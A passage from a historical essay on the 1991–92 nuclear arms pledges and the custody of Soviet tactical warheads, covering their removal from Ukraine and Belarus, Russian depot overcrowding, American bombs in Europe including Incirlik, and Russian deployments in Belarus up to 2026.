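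Gorbachev saw them the same way. On the telephone he compared Bush's plan to Reykjavik, the 1986 summit where he and Ronald Reagan had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and in his television speech he said Bush was continuing the work begun there. This was partly flattery, and it also let him present a hurried response as a success for his own policy. But his record since 1986 makes it plausible that he would have welcomed the American offer even if the republics had been calm.

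Before the coup, however, Moscow had hoped to trade its large numerical advantage in ground-launched weapons for cuts in NATO's aircraft. In October 1991 it gave up the ground-launched weapons and received no cuts in aircraft. Bush was destroying the American shells regardless, so Gorbachev could have kept his own to bargain with. His long-standing aims explain why he liked the proposal, but the danger in the republics and his need for American support better explain why he stopped holding out for cuts in aircraft.

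Sokov and Potter note that Gorbachev also proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement on tactical weapons, with verification. The United States was not ready for that, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist.

### The meaning of central storage

Gorbachev did not define the "central storage" to which he would send the warheads he kept. The Director of Central Intelligence thought he might mean the 28 national stockpile sites, or perhaps only those in Russia, which would put most warheads a long way from the ships and aircraft that might use them. But US analysts could not tell whether he meant this or whether those sites had enough room, and the warheads might instead stay much closer to the forces.

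The Russian government later took the term to mean any depot under the 12th Main Directorate. This definition is less reassuring about how quickly Russia could rearm its forces, but it makes sense for keeping custody, which depends more on whom the custodians obey than on how far away they are.

Even by this definition, the transfer may have taken years, because the directorate did not take over the navy's weapons until 1998. Many of the naval warheads that came ashore after Gorbachev's speech probably stayed with naval custodians until then.

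The army's warheads also needed storage, because the Soviet Union would take until 2000 to destroy them. American officials were already looking for ways to make them safer until then. The National Security Council's *Tactical Systems Paper* (1991), a first outline dated 31 October, lists breakaway republics and units, terrorists and profiteers as groups that might seize warheads. The officials considered asking the Soviets to tag every weapon and to store fuses separately, so that anyone who captured a depot would not have usable bombs. They also considered separate storage for tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion.

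The same officials noticed that Ukraine opposed sending its warheads to Russia but had no plant that could dismantle them. Gorbachev's promise to destroy the shells may have sounded better in Kyiv than a promise to hand them to Russia, but they would have to go to Russia either way.

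## Moving the warheads out of Ukraine and Belarus

When the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, Russia took over Gorbachev's promises, but many of the warheads they covered were now in other countries. Budjeryn counts about 2,600 tactical weapons in Ukraine and more than 100 in Belarus. All of them had left for Russia by early May 1992. This withdrawal, more than any other of the period, was about who should hold the weapons. The Russian and American governments spoke of securing them, while some Ukrainian officers thought Russia was disarming their country.

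### American plans in the autumn of 1991

American officials had started planning before the Soviet Union broke up. A National Security Council outline dated 31 October 1991 proposed disabling the Soviet tactical warheads, tagging them for an inventory, and consolidating them in secure places away from combat units. Consolidation would leave fewer depots for a breakaway unit to seize.

The outline called for a collective authority in which all the republics had a say, and for avoiding "the appearance and reality of favoring Russia". But any plan to dismantle the warheads favoured Russia, because Russia had the plants for dismantling them.

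The officials had not decided how many storage sites they wanted, what they would offer republics that cooperated, or what they would do to those that refused. They also wondered whether the United States would accept similar steps for its own warheads awaiting dismantlement. They expected even interim measures to take months or years, and neither government had much new money for them. A further paper, dated 4 November, added suggestions about strategic forces.

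On 12 December, James Baker, the secretary of state, said publicly that the United States wanted a single authority to control all Soviet nuclear weapons. It also wanted any republic that became fully independent to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers. Budjeryn reports that Scowcroft and Cheney had at first welcomed having nuclear weapons outside Russia, because it would break up the Soviet strategic arms complex and strengthen the republics against Moscow.

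### Cheney's arithmetic and the Nunn-Lugar programme

On 15 December Cheney explained on television how little room for error there was. He assumed the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons. Even if they did an excellent job and kept control of 99 per cent, he said, as many as 250 (one per cent of the lower estimate) could still be loose. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) treats this as a prediction, but it reads more like an illustration, since Cheney gave no reason for choosing 99 per cent.

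To expect to lose no more than one warhead out of 25,000, for example, a government would need a success rate of 99.996 per cent. But warheads were unlikely to disappear one at a time. American intelligence had counted 146 storage locations for 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads, an average of roughly 50 to 100 at each. A large loss was most likely to happen if a whole depot was lost, perhaps together with its guards, which was a good reason to empty the depots in unstable places first.

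Congress had already voted money for the problem. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed the funding, drew heavily on the study by Kurt Campbell's group at Harvard. On 25 November the Senate voted 88 to 8 to provide $500 million to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan transport, store, disable and destroy nuclear and chemical weapons, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*. The House cut this to $400 million, and Bush signed the bill on 12 December. The Pentagon had to take the money from its existing budget.

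The National Security Archive gives the Nunn-Lugar programme much of the credit for preventing warheads from leaking. This is more plausible for later years than for the transfer of the tactical weapons, because the law was less than five months old when the last of them left Ukraine, and Russian crews moved them. De Andreis and Calogero say that much of the early Western aid was for transport, but some of it was still only an offer in spring 1992. In March, for instance, Britain said it was ready to give Russia armoured vehicles and 250 containers for carrying dismantled warheads.

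Some Russians distrusted the help. On 16 March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons so that they could bring the weapons under American control. Ukrainian officials suspected Russia of much the same thing. The American planners had proposed an inventory, but as a way to notice thefts. Primakov did think that some agreements with Washington could benefit both sides.

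### From the December agreements to the March halt

On 21 December 1991, in Almaty, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to move all tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992, for dismantling under joint supervision. On 30 December, in Minsk, the new Commonwealth of Independent States put the former Soviet arsenal under a joint command. According to Russia in Global Affairs, the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons by agreement with the other three leaders. The warheads stayed with the former Soviet custodians, who now served the joint command but in practice answered to Moscow.

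Ukraine had its own reasons to agree. Its parliament had declared in 1990 that the country would become free of nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster. Another reason was independence. Volodymyr Vasylenko, a diplomat who helped draft the declaration, argued that a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent because any nuclear force there would remain tied to Russia's technology and control systems.

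Ukrainians found it easier to accept giving up the weapons than giving them to Russia. Leonid Kravchuk, soon to be president, said in September 1991 that Ukraine opposed moving nuclear weapons from one republic to another. In October the foreign minister, Anatoliy Zlenko, asked for the weapons to be destroyed, with "full guarantees" that nobody would use them first. The Almaty agreement met this concern by promising joint supervision, but left the details to later talks.

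The transfers were well under way by then. *The Power of the NPT* (Budjeryn, 2016) dates their start to September 1991 or earlier, and on 6 February 1992 Kravchuk said that about half of Ukraine's 2,200 tactical weapons had already gone. Mykola Filatov, who commanded a strategic missile division in Ukraine at the time, remembers a later start. In The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine’s leadership should have fought to keep its tactical nuclear weapons* (2024), he dates the first train to 14 February. He may mean the first train on the schedule that Ukraine's new defence ministry drew up in January.

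According to an account that De Andreis and Calogero quote, crews mechanically disabled each warhead before shipment, so the Russians did carry out one part of the American plan. They put no more than two warheads in a railway wagon and only one in a lorry. Armoured vehicles drove between the lorries, aircraft covered the convoy, and the authorities closed public roads whenever more than three warheads were travelling. On 27 February General Sergei Zelentsov, who was in charge of the transfers, said that Moscow wanted to finish in May, two months early.

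At about the same time, Kravchuk suspended the shipments. He announced this on 12 March and explained that Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads. By then about 57 per cent of the warheads had left Ukraine.

His concern was reasonable, since nobody had yet arranged the joint supervision promised in Almaty. But Kravchuk was also in a dispute with Moscow over control of the armed forces in Ukraine. In February, aircrews had flown six bombers from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never returned them. Both countries claimed the Black Sea Fleet, whose Russian commander had kept a Ukrainian delegation waiting at his gates for two hours, then refused to see it. The warheads were among the few things in Ukraine that both Moscow and Washington badly wanted. American military intelligence concluded that Kravchuk did not intend to keep them and was using them as leverage, and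 Budjeryn agrees.

### The April agreement and the last trains

The quarrel over the fleet worsened in early April. Russia's vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, told sailors in Sevastopol that the fleet had always been Russian and always would be. On 5 April Kravchuk ordered his defence ministry to take direct control of all forces in the country, and two days later Yeltsin declared the fleet Russian. On 9 April the Ukrainian parliament endorsed the halt in shipments until an international mechanism that included Ukraine could confirm that Russia was dismantling the warheads. The resolution only set a condition for removing the weapons, though Filatov recalls it as a ban.

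Kravchuk and Yeltsin then settled the matter with an agreement that allowed Ukrainian observers at the Russian plants and kept the July deadline. Sources date the agreement anywhere from 10 to 18 April. De Andreis and Calogero attribute Ukraine's decision to resume the transfers to strong international pressure, particularly from Baker.

Filatov says that the trains started again on 21 April and that crews worked around the clock. The last train crossed the border on the night of 5 to 6 May. If 43 per cent of 2,600 warheads were still in Ukraine, the crews moved about 1,100 in fifteen days, or some 75 a day. The pace had been far slower before the halt, when the share removed rose only from about half to 57 per cent between early February and mid-March.

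Moscow announced on 6 May that it had finished withdrawing the tactical warheads from Ukraine. Kravchuk had spent the previous two months insisting on a say in the process, but he learned that it was over from journalists' questions while he was in Washington on his first official visit.

Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine could have stopped the shipments. The halt may have coincided with a pause that the Russian military had already planned, and Kravchuk may only have been threatening to obstruct the trains when they resumed. But then it is unclear why Yeltsin negotiated at all and conceded even token observers. Ukraine did not have custody of the warheads and could not have taken them without a fight, but it probably could have delayed the transfer by causing trouble at the depots and on the railways.

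### How many warheads there were

The figures for Ukraine vary by a factor of nearly two.

| Source | Tactical weapons in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Kravchuk, February 1992 | 2,200 |
| Budjeryn | About 2,600 |
| NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* | 2,650–4,200 |
| RFE/RL, 2025 | 2,800–4,200 |

The estimates differ mainly because Moscow kept the true number secret, so everyone outside the custodial system was estimating. The two ranges share an upper limit and may well come from the same estimate. Timing probably matters too, because a count for early 1991 would include warheads that had left before Kravchuk spoke. Aircraft weapons may also explain some of the disagreement. Long-range cruise missiles are usually classed as strategic, and counts of those in Ukraine run from 588 to more than 1,000, so an estimate that classed some of them as tactical could be off by hundreds.

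*An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* gives a figure of about 2,000 in its entry for the last shipment, which included bombs, torpedoes, cruise missiles and anti-aircraft warheads. This is probably a rough total for the whole transfer. It can hardly be the number moved after the halt, because if 2,000 were the remaining 43 per cent, Ukraine would have started with more than 4,600, above even the highest estimate.

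The joint command held the warheads, and its officers did not report to Kyiv, so the Ukrainian government presumably had no reliable list of its own. In 2025, Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, still gave the number of weapons as a range, with the high and low ends 1,400 apart.

### Securing the weapons or disarming Ukraine

Skipalskiy gives the most hostile account of the transfer. He told RFE/RL, an international broadcaster, that Russia was determined to strip Ukraine of its tactical weapons no matter what, because they were the easiest nuclear weapons to keep. An artillery shell, unlike a strategic missile, could lie in storage for decades with little attention. He ordered a review, and its report recommended cancelling the transfer. Skipalskiy says he saw Yevhen Marchuk, the head of the security service, put the report in a folder to take to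 the president. The removals then stopped for two weeks and started again without explanation.

His memory of a two-week pause does not match the record, in which shipments stopped in late February or March and resumed in April. The report may have influenced Kravchuk, but he had other reasons to act, and he never publicly asked to keep the tactical weapons.

Skipalskiy also describes local resistance. Civilian officials in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, which had a large depot, began to say the removal was a mistake, and a similar confrontation took place in the western town of Sambir. Soldiers wrote letters of concern. But the officers at the depots were still in a chain of command that led to Moscow, and when their superiors told them that Kyiv had agreed, they loaded the trains. Afterwards, he says, the Russians and their Ukrainian supporters boasted that they had taken the meat and left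 Ukraine the bones.

He also blames Washington. In his view, Moscow frightened the Americans with talk of nuclear terrorism and poor control, and they then helped to pressure Ukraine. The Americans did apply pressure, but they did not need Moscow to make them fear terrorism. Their own planners were already worried about it in October, when the Soviet government was still assuring foreigners that it had everything under control.

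The usual reply is that Ukraine could not have controlled or maintained the weapons. This argument is strongest for strategic missiles, which depended on codes, satellites and command posts in Russia. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian defence-industry official, wrote in 1994 that Soviet warheads had a permitted life of 12 years and became dangerous after that. He advised Moscow to stop asking for the strategic warheads left in Ukraine, because Ukraine would eventually have to ask and pay Russia to take them. Kataev had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and his advice did not concern tactical weapons, which had left Ukraine two years earlier.

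Skipalskiy is probably right that the tactical weapons were the ones Ukraine could most easily have kept. Filatov, who knew how much care strategic warheads needed, told The Ukrainian Week that tactical ones could have stayed in warehouses for years without complex maintenance. Many also had weak locks, so whoever took over the depots might have been able to use some of the shells fairly soon. For the same reasons, these weapons worried Moscow and Washington most.

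Ukraine would have struggled to keep the warheads for long. Filatov concedes that it lacked the full set of plants for making and dismantling warheads, and he thought building those plants would have taken vast funds and at least two or three years. Any warhead that used tritium would also have needed fresh supplies, because half of the gas decays in about twelve years. Ukraine would first have had to take the depots from custodians who obeyed Moscow, while it was asking Western governments for recognition and aid. Filatov thought other countries would not have allowed it.

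Both officers were speaking after Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, and hindsight shapes what they say. Filatov believes there would probably be no Russian troops in Ukraine today if it had kept the tactical weapons, but nobody can test that. In the spring of 1992 the Ukrainian debate was mostly about equal treatment with Russia and proof that the weapons were being destroyed. According to the minister Yuri Kostenko, who took part in the Defence Council's discussion of nuclear policy on 2 April, it concentrated on how to disarm safely. A few days later General Volodymyr Tolubko won an ovation in parliament for proposing to keep 46 strategic nuclear missiles, rather than tactical weapons.

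### The dispute over observers

The April agreement did not give Ukraine the proof it wanted. Filatov says that Ukrainian officers at the Russian plants stood at the workshop entrance and watched the warheads go in. Skipalskiy says that the Russians showed the observers a building, told them it was the processing facility and let nobody inside. In both accounts, no Ukrainian saw a warhead taken apart.

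Russia had a legitimate reason to keep observers out of the workshop, since they might have learned how the warheads were designed. But observers at the door could confirm only that a warhead had arrived, not that it was dismantled. Filatov has no doubt that Russia never dismantled a significant number of the warheads, especially the newest. He offers no direct evidence for this, but the observers could not have disproved it.

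Ukraine also received little for the weapons at the time. In December 1992 its foreign ministry claimed ownership of all the components of the warheads, including the tactical ones, and its parliament later asked for compensation for the nuclear material in them. The material was valuable. In early 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, diluted into reactor fuel, for an estimated $12 billion. By then the tactical warheads were in Russia, and Ukraine could no longer bargain with them.

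### The removal from Belarus

Belarus gave up its tactical weapons in the spring of 1992 without halting the transfers or asking for anything in return. Commonwealth officials told De Andreis and Calogero in early March that, outside Russia, only Ukraine still had any, so most or all of the Belarusian weapons had probably gone by then. Belarus had far fewer to move than Ukraine, little more than 100 by Budjeryn's figure.

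Belarus shared Ukraine's worry about what happened to the warheads in Russia. On 14 March, two days after Kravchuk's announcement, its acting defence minister, Petr Chaus, complained that there was little information about where and how Russia was destroying them. But he repeated that Belarus wanted to be free of nuclear weapons, and the government did not pursue the matter.

The difference came from how the two countries saw Russia. Nationalists who regarded Moscow as an oppressor held about a tenth of the seats in the Belarusian parliament, while opposition parties in Ukraine held about a quarter. Unlike Ukraine, Belarus had no dispute with Russia over the Black Sea Fleet, and it depended on Russia to help pay for the large Soviet military establishment on its territory. Relative to its size, it had also suffered more from Chernobyl than any other country. The American negotiator James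 Goodby later compared persuading Belarus to disarm to "kicking open an open door". Belarus had the same doubts about whether the warheads would be destroyed but let them go anyway, which suggests that Ukraine halted its transfers more because of its relations with Russia than because of the warheads.

### Full depots in Russia

The transfer solved one custody problem but created another, because Russia's depots had not been built for so many warheads. De Andreis and Calogero estimate that the military moved some 6,000 tactical warheads into Russia in less than six months. In April 1992 a British newspaper quoted Zelentsov as saying, "There isn't a single storage facility that hasn't been filled to capacity." An official at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two weapons design centres, said that warheads were going to old bases that were never designed to take more. The military temporarily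 stored some warheads in depots meant for conventional ammunition.

Handler collected two Russian estimates of the overcrowding. One put the depots in rear areas at 135 to 220 per cent of their capacity, the other at 118 to 207 per cent. The ranges are wide because the analysts did not know precisely how many warheads there were or how many the depots could hold. Even the low figures mean that the depots held more warheads than they were designed for.

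Overcrowding makes warheads harder to count and inspect, and it forces commanders to use buildings with weaker protection, though it does not by itself make theft easy, since a crowded bunker can still have good guards. Building new depots made little sense when Russia was supposed to destroy most of the warheads within a few years, so it needed to dismantle them faster. Russia's atomic energy ministry said that its plants could handle about 5,500 to 6,000 a year. The CIA was sure only of 1,500, though it considered 4,000 credible, and the actual rate in the mid-1990s was reportedly 2,000 to 3,000. In late 1996 Igor Valynkin, then deputy head of the 12th Main Directorate, told a parliamentary committee that the plants were behind schedule, which left the depots overloaded with expired warheads and others awaiting disassembly. His testimony gives some support to Filatov's suspicion about the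 warheads from Ukraine, but it is evidence of delay and does not show that Russia meant to keep them.

Nuclear staff were under strain too. In July 1993 the atomic energy minister told Yeltsin that the two design centres had not paid that month's salaries. Two years later a member of parliament wrote that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation". The US embassy reported in 1994 that Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and on isolating people and materials, with few of the protective measures used at American sites. These reports are mainly about laboratories and nuclear materials rather than military depots, but the same economic crisis affected the whole system.

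Russia also faced separatism within its own borders. When war began in Chechnya in December 1994, the army ran its operations from the nearby town of Mozdok, which also had a base for strategic nuclear bombers. Russia then still kept its nuclear forces at more than 100 sites. But the warheads were at least all in one country under a single government, rather than spread across fifteen republics as in 1990.

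### Whether any warheads went missing

The most persistent rumours concerned Kazakhstan. From January 1992, British and German publications reported that it had sold nuclear weapons or components to Iran. The Kazakh government called the reports provocations, and on 17 March Zelentsov denied that any tactical warheads from Kazakhstan were missing. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, later admitted that visitors from Iran and "some Arab states" had shown interest in the missiles in early 1992. There were therefore possible buyers, but there is no good evidence that anyone sold them a warhead.

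The National Security Archive concluded in 2016 that no warheads had leaked. De Andreis and Calogero found no serious incident in the transfers of 1992, which they credited to the competence of the Russian crews. The custodians could have used serial numbers to notice a missing warhead, but they would have had strong reasons to keep quiet about it. The tagging that American planners proposed in 1991 would have let foreign governments check for missing warheads themselves, but in 1995 De Andreis and Calogero were still calling for a verified count of the world's warheads.

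## Weapons that stayed in the field and weapons that came back

By the summer of 1992 the former Soviet tactical warheads were apparently all in Russia, and the United States had brought home its ground-launched and naval weapons. It left some of its aircraft bombs in Europe, and about 100 are still there. Since then Russia has given its army new nuclear warheads and built what appears to be a nuclear warhead depot in Belarus, while the United States has begun developing a new nuclear missile for its navy.

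### American bombs in Europe

Bush left the bombs out of his September pledge mainly because NATO still wanted some American nuclear weapons in Europe. European governments saw them as insurance against a suddenly reassertive Russia, officials said in early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plans to Cut A-Bombs in Europe by Half*. NATO's doctrine also allowed it to use nuclear weapons to stop an overwhelming conventional attack, though since 1990 the alliance had called them weapons of last resort. While preparing the September measures, the administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but a Pentagon official said it rejected the idea to avoid suggesting that Europe could become "safe for conventional war". Once the shells and missiles were gone, the bombs were the only American nuclear weapons left on European soil to support the option of first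 use.

The United States had up to 1,500 nuclear bombs assigned to NATO forces, more than the alliance needed, and officials expected to remove between 500 and 1,000. The bombs had lost much of their military value when the Warsaw Pact ended, and some allies were reluctant to host aircraft that could deliver them. NATO agreed to the cut in October 1991. Press reports put the cut at about half, from 1,400 bombs to 700.

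The number of bombs in Europe kept falling. Handler estimated that there were 180 in 2001, according to NTI, though other estimates ranged from 150 to 500. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 remain, at six bases in Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey.

The last hundred bombs have been harder to remove because the reasons for keeping them are largely political. In a 2022 factsheet, NATO said sharing the nuclear mission demonstrates unity among the allies, gives them a say in nuclear policy, and helps prevent more European countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. These benefits don't depend much on the number of bombs, but they would probably disappear if all the bombs were removed.

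Each host also has to consider the others. In 2009 a new German government promised in its coalition agreement to seek to have the bombs removed from Germany. A leaked American cable from that November, which Lewis (2010) discusses in *NATO Nukes*, records that the chancellor's security adviser, Christoph Heusgen, distanced her office from the promise. He told Philip Gordon, an American assistant secretary of state, that it made no sense to withdraw 20 bombs unilaterally while Russia kept thousands. Gordon warned that if the bombs left Germany, and perhaps Belgium and the Netherlands, Turkey could find it politically very difficult to keep the ones it hosted.

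Russia's position made a withdrawal even less likely. In June 2005, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia refused further talks on tactical weapons until the American bombs had left Europe. The United States replied that all NATO members would have to make that decision. In 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said that the United States could remove the bombs if Russia reduced its tactical arsenal in exchange. Bush had refused to wait for that kind of deal in 1991, and no one has reached one since.

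Custody of the bombs has occasionally looked doubtful. In early 2010, Belgian peace activists filmed themselves inside the fence at Kleine Brogel, an air base in Belgium, as posts collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombspotting* describe. A military spokesman said they had been among the 11 aircraft shelters that did not hold nuclear weapons, which revealed that the bombs were in the base's other 11. The activists had entered the base again by October.

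NATO dealt with such problems by strengthening the bases. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) describes vaults beneath the shelter floors, new double fences and $385 million of approved upgrades to storage, security and communications. A government that trusts the host country can pay for better security instead of withdrawing its weapons.

### Incirlik and the coup attempt of July 2016

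The hardest test of that trust came in Turkey on the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the military tried to overthrow the government. The authorities closed the airspace around Incirlik, the air base in southern Turkey where the United States keeps its bombs, and cut off the base's outside electricity for about a week. They also arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters.

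There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs at Incirlik, which were in underground vaults guarded by American airmen. This was a minor scare compared with 1991, because the custodians obeyed Washington throughout, whereas the Soviet defence minister had joined the coup in Moscow. But reinforcements would have had to fly through airspace that Turkey had just closed.

The bombs were still in Turkey three years later. In October 2019, the New York Times reported that American officials had reviewed plans for evacuating them in an emergency. Aaron Stein, a specialist on Turkey, thought the danger was exaggerated. On a podcast recorded in response to the report (Stein, Pellegrino and Lewis 2019, *Tailkits and the Turks*), he doubted that any country would "create a little improvised nuclear weapons arsenal" from bombs it had seized. His point applies better to a government,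 which would have to face the consequences, than to a group of desperate officers.

No evacuation followed, as far as anyone outside the American government can tell. In July 2023 senior American air force officers visited Incirlik to discuss its "surety mission", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 bombs are there now, compared with 90 in 2000. Some of the bombs probably left before the coup attempt, since in 2015 the base put a new security fence around only 21 of its 33 shelters with vaults. But the published figures don't show how many left after July 2016, so a quiet partial withdrawal is possible.

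Military need hardly explains why the rest stayed. Turkey does not let the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so in a crisis American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs. Turkey is also the only host country that is not buying the F-35A, the new aircraft for the mission. The bombs at Incirlik are therefore probably among the least useful in Europe, as well as the least secure. Washington most likely left them there because removing them would have shown publicly that it did not trust an ally. The Soviet command avoided this embarrassment when it emptied its depots in the Caucasus, because it was moving its own weapons within its own country and denied doing so.

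### Russia's account of what it destroyed

Russia has never published a list of the warheads it destroyed. According to Sokov and Potter, it gave NATO percentages from 1997 but stopped after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. Since then the evidence has been occasional statements by Russian officials, which are hard to reconcile.

In 2000 the Russian delegation told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. At another meeting on the treaty in 2004, it said implementation was "almost complete" and blamed limited money and dismantling capacity for the delay. Russia had still not finished destroying the army's warheads, all of which Gorbachev had promised to destroy. The delegation said Russia had by then reduced its tactical weapons by 75 per cent.

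Six months later the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, which a spokesman called a gesture of goodwill rather than an obligation. In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to its artillery shells, its nuclear mines, and its warheads for air defence and land-based naval aircraft. Russia apparently kept destroying warheads anyway. In 2007 Verkhovtsev, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, gave the most detailed account so far.

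| Warheads for | Pledges of 1991–92 | Verkhovtsev's claim in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all | Elimination complete |
| Air force | Destroy half | Cut by 50 per cent |
| Air and missile defence | Destroy half | Cut by 60 per cent |
| Navy | Destroy a third | Cut by 30 per cent on nuclear submarines |

If these figures are right, Russia kept its promises almost exactly, cutting slightly less than promised in the navy and slightly more in air defence. But they are hard to reconcile with the 75 per cent cut that Russian officials have claimed since 2004. Verkhovtsev's cuts come to between 62 and 65 per cent of all tactical warheads, based on the estimates for 1991 by Arbatov or by Norris and Arkin. They would reach 75 per cent only if the army had held more than half of the warheads, a much larger share than either estimate gives it.

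Nobody outside Russia can settle the question, because the Russian government has still not published how many weapons it started with. The American record is far more open, but it has discrepancies too. The United States was supposed to destroy its entire stock of 850 Lance warheads, but according to NTI, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The extra warheads may have been retired before Bush's speech.

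Russia departed most clearly from the pledges on short-range missiles, for which Moscow had promised to keep no nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia destroyed many but not all of the army's warheads, and that it produced new ones for the Iskander, a missile launcher that had replaced the older Tochka in about a dozen brigades by 2019. They now estimate that Russia has about 230 warheads for ground-launched missiles. Verkhovtsev may still have been telling the truth in 2007, if the army had given up its Soviet warheads and received the new ones later.

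Russia cited the pledges again when this became useful. In February 2018, responding to an American policy review that proposed a new nuclear missile for the US Navy, its foreign ministry said the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today". By then, most of Russia's missile brigades already had the Iskander.

### How many weapons are left

The best defence of the pledges is how few tactical weapons remain.

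| | 1991 | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | About 200 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | About 1,800 |

The figures for 1991 and 2001 come from NTI, which takes them largely from Handler, and those for 2026 come from the Federation of American Scientists' nuclear notebooks, a regular series of estimates. By these figures, the American tactical arsenal has shrunk by 97 per cent and the Russian one by about 90 per cent. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty has, and the two countries dismantled most of those weapons. "At least" is too confident, because the total reaches 25,000 only if Arbatov's high estimate for 1991 is correct. NTI's estimate that perhaps 17,000 had been removed by the early 2000s is safer, and that is still a very large reduction.

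Sceptics reply that most of these weapons would have been retired anyway. Arbatov said in 1999 that the warheads Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to dismantle would have become obsolete regardless. The American record supports him, since the United States had retired its nuclear land mines and several types of rocket before September 1991 without any pledge. But obsolete warheads can sit in depots for many years, and the worry in 1991 was losing custody of warheads stored there. At the least, the pledges gave both governments a public reason to empty the depots sooner.

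The present Russian figure is uncertain too. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia had 1,794 tactical warheads in March 2026:

- 767 for the navy
- 488 for the air force
- 307 for air, missile and coastal defence
- 232 for ground-launched missiles

That month US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the number at "up to 2,000". It was the first time in more than thirty years that the US government had disclosed how many warheads it thought Russia had in total. Kristensen and colleagues raised their own estimate as a result, so the two figures are not independent. Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn that governments and researchers may cite one another in this way until a guess looks like a fact.

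The trend in Russia's tactical arsenal is more certain than its size. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted that the arsenal would grow significantly over the following decade, but in March 2026 the State Department still saw no sign of a large-scale increase. Russia does not want to cut further either. It has rejected American attempts to negotiate limits and says these weapons compensate for NATO's stronger conventional forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

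Russia has also kept its warheads concentrated. It has about 40 permanent storage sites for nuclear weapons of all kinds, whereas the Soviet Union had more than 500 in 1990. In December 2024 Putin said it was important to keep non-strategic forces "on constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no indication that Russia normally fits warheads to tactical missiles or aircraft. Most or all of the warheads are probably still in the large national depots. Storing them centrally may be the part of Gorbachev's promises that does the most to prevent theft, and Russia still does it although its government has denied that the promises were binding.

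### Russian weapons in Belarus

In 2005 Russia told another conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its tactical weapons were deployed "only within the national territory". In March 2023 Putin announced that he would station some in Belarus. He said the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, had long asked for them, and he compared the plan to the stationing of American bombs in Europe, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Weapons in Europe*.

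Russia has given Belarus Iskander launchers and adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. Near Asipovichy, in central Belarus, part of a Cold War nuclear depot now has air defences, a guarded entrance and four layers of fencing. New housing nearby is probably for the 12th Main Directorate.

It is much less clear whether any warheads have arrived. Lukashenko said in December 2023 that the shipments were complete, and a year later he said that Belarus had "dozens" of warheads. But Russia would most likely deliver them by train, and in March 2026 the railway line and loading platform inside the depot were still unfinished. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence either way. In June, Channel 24's *У НАТО відповіли, чи є російська ядерна зброя на території Білорусі* (2026) reported still no confirmation.

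In May 2026 the Russian and Belarusian armies rehearsed delivering mock warheads to Belarusian missile units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). Many analysts had dismissed the two countries' nuclear arrangement as political, with little military use. An Iskander missile in Belarus can reach targets in Poland and Lithuania, but so can one in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between those two countries.

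Custody is the main difference from 1991. The danger then was that newly independent Belarus would inherit warheads that Moscow no longer controlled. Analysts believe that Russia would now keep control of any warheads there, through the same directorate that removed the Soviet ones in 1992. Moscow evidently considers Lukashenko's government dependent enough to be a safe host. It may be right, but his government faced mass protests in 2020, and the depots could still be there after he leaves office.

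Lukashenko has suggested that the deployment is negotiable. In November 2026 he told a French magazine that he did not rule out removing Russia's nuclear-capable missiles if that helped bring peace to Europe, according to Charter 97's *Лукашенко допустил вывод российских ракет с ядерным зарядом из Беларуси* (2026). These missiles include the Oreshnik, a longer-range weapon that Russia appears to have deployed in Belarus in December 2025. Kravchuk also used the warheads in Ukraine as leverage in 1992, but Moscow wanted those weapons back.

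### The new American missile and the bases in Britain

The United States is reversing its own naval withdrawal more slowly. The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile in 2018, eight years after Obama decided to retire the nuclear Tomahawk. The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile. The administration's objections resembled the Navy's complaints before 1991 about training, security procedures and lost space for conventional weapons.

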